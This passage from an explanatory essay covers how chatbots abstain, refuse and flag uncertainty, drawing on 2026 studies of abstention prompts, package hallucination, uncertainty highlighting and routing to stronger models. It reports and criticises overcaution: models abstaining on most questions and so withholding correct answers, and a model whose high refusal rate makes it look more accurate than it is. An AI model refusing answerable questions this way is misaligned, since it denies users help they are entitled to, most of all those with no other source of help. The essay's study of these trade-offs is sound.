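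The wording of the instructions can also cause a high abstention rate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, telling the models to answer only if they were 90% sure, rather than 50%, made almost no difference. When forced to answer, the models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so they must have withheld many right answers when they answered only 9%.

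Moon also tested a separate program that decided, in place of the model, whether to give an answer. It took the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers, and let the answer through only if the result passed the threshold. This worked better than the instruction at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse than the instruction at 75%. A developer would therefore need to keep checking such a filter against the questions people ask.

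Refusals can make a model look more accurate than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of replies containing an invented package, at 2.15%, but it refused 31.5% of requests. Among the requests it accepted, the rate was about 3.1%. Of all the packages it named, 5.02% were invented, the highest share of the five models tested.

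Tests that use only invented subjects have a similar weakness, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified 200 made-up species and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%, and gpt-5-nano, a very small model, had the lowest. That fits OpenAI's argument that a model doesn't need much knowledge to abstain when it should, but gpt-5-nano may also decline to classify many real species. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

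*PhantomBench* also suggests that models are more likely to give false replies when a question assumes that something exists. Models gave false replies 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A developer could have a chatbot judge whether a concept exists before explaining what it means.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that this rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If Gemini got half the questions right, it answered about two in 100 wrongly and declined about 48.

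In June, arrowtsx.dev listed rates of 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, has since updated it, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that at least one leading model is now far more likely to decline a question it can't answer than its rivals were a few months earlier. The rate doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered.

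### Marking the doubtful part

An unsure chatbot can still be useful by giving a less specific answer that is more likely to be true, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". It can also state its confidence or mark a particular claim as doubtful. Marking one claim seems more useful than a standing disclaimer, because the user then knows which claim to check.

Bo and colleagues tested this on real users, with disappointing results. They showed one group GPT-4o's advice with words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting followed 38% of the bad advice, compared with 56% for people who saw plain advice. But they also followed less of the good advice, 52% compared with 66%. Only the drop in following bad advice was statistically significant,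 and people's accuracy did not significantly improve.

Taken at face value, those figures mean that highlighting causes more mistakes than it prevents if more than about 56% of the chatbot's suggestions are right. A current chatbot's accuracy would usually be well above that.

One problem is that the highlighting was based on the model's uncertainty about which word to use, not about whether the fact was right. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities when it has the fact right, or give a high probability to a false date. The researchers told people what the colours meant but not how they had chosen the words to highlight. People rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and spent longer on it. Their confidence also rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to do so.

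Highlighting may suit some tasks better than others. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it reduced overreliance among people searching for information. People doing a search can look up a highlighted claim, but Bo and colleagues asked their own participants not to use outside sources.

Marking some claims as doubtful may also lead people to trust everything else. Akimitsu similarly argues that reviewers are least likely to check the problems a model rates as easy, which is where red herrings do the most damage. Akimitsu did not test how reviewers behave, but arithmetic shows how flags could backfire. Suppose people check 30% of a chatbot's answers at random and catch every error in them, so they catch about 30% of all its errors. The chatbot then starts flagging its doubtful answers, and people check only those. They catch more errors than before if the flags cover half of the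 errors, but slightly fewer if the flags cover 27%, as a flag on the hardest-rated economics problems would.

### Sending the question somewhere else

A chatbot that would otherwise say "I don't know" can pass the question to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send easy maths problems to cheap models and risky ones to expensive models. On one set of problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The user doesn't have to do anything, and gets an answer even if there is no expert to ask.

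Developers can also have the chatbot refer the user to a person, as chatbots often do with medical questions. No study seems to have measured whether such referrals reduce users' errors. The British trial gives some reason for doubt, because people using chatbots chose the right level of care less often than the models did alone. A referral helps only if the chatbot recognises the danger and the user follows the advice and can reach someone.

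The scoring rule for abstention hides this last condition. It gives every abstention zero points, as if the matter ended there, but a real user goes on to do something else. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right and a wrong answer costs three points. Answering has an expected score of −0.2, so the chatbot should abstain. What happens next depends on the user:

| What the user does after a refusal | Expected score | Effect of the refusal |
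|---|---|---|
| Asks a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time | 0.96 | Gains 1.16 points |
| Drops the question without harm | 0 | Gains 0.2 points |
| Guesses, and is right half the time | −1.0 | Loses 0.8 points |

As with an avoidance rule, whether a refusal helps depends on the user's fallback. A chatbot with a fixed 75% threshold would refuse all three users and leave the third worse off.

Needless refusals have the same main drawback as avoidance rules, the loss of correct answers, but they impose it on everyone. A person with no doctor to call can break a rule against asking ChatGPT about a medicine, but can't make ChatGPT answer. It would be more useful to give that person the likely answer, say how sure the chatbot is, and name the fact that a pharmacist should confirm. A developer could test whether this kind of reply also leads to fewer mistakes by giving it to some users and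 a plain referral to others, then comparing what they do.
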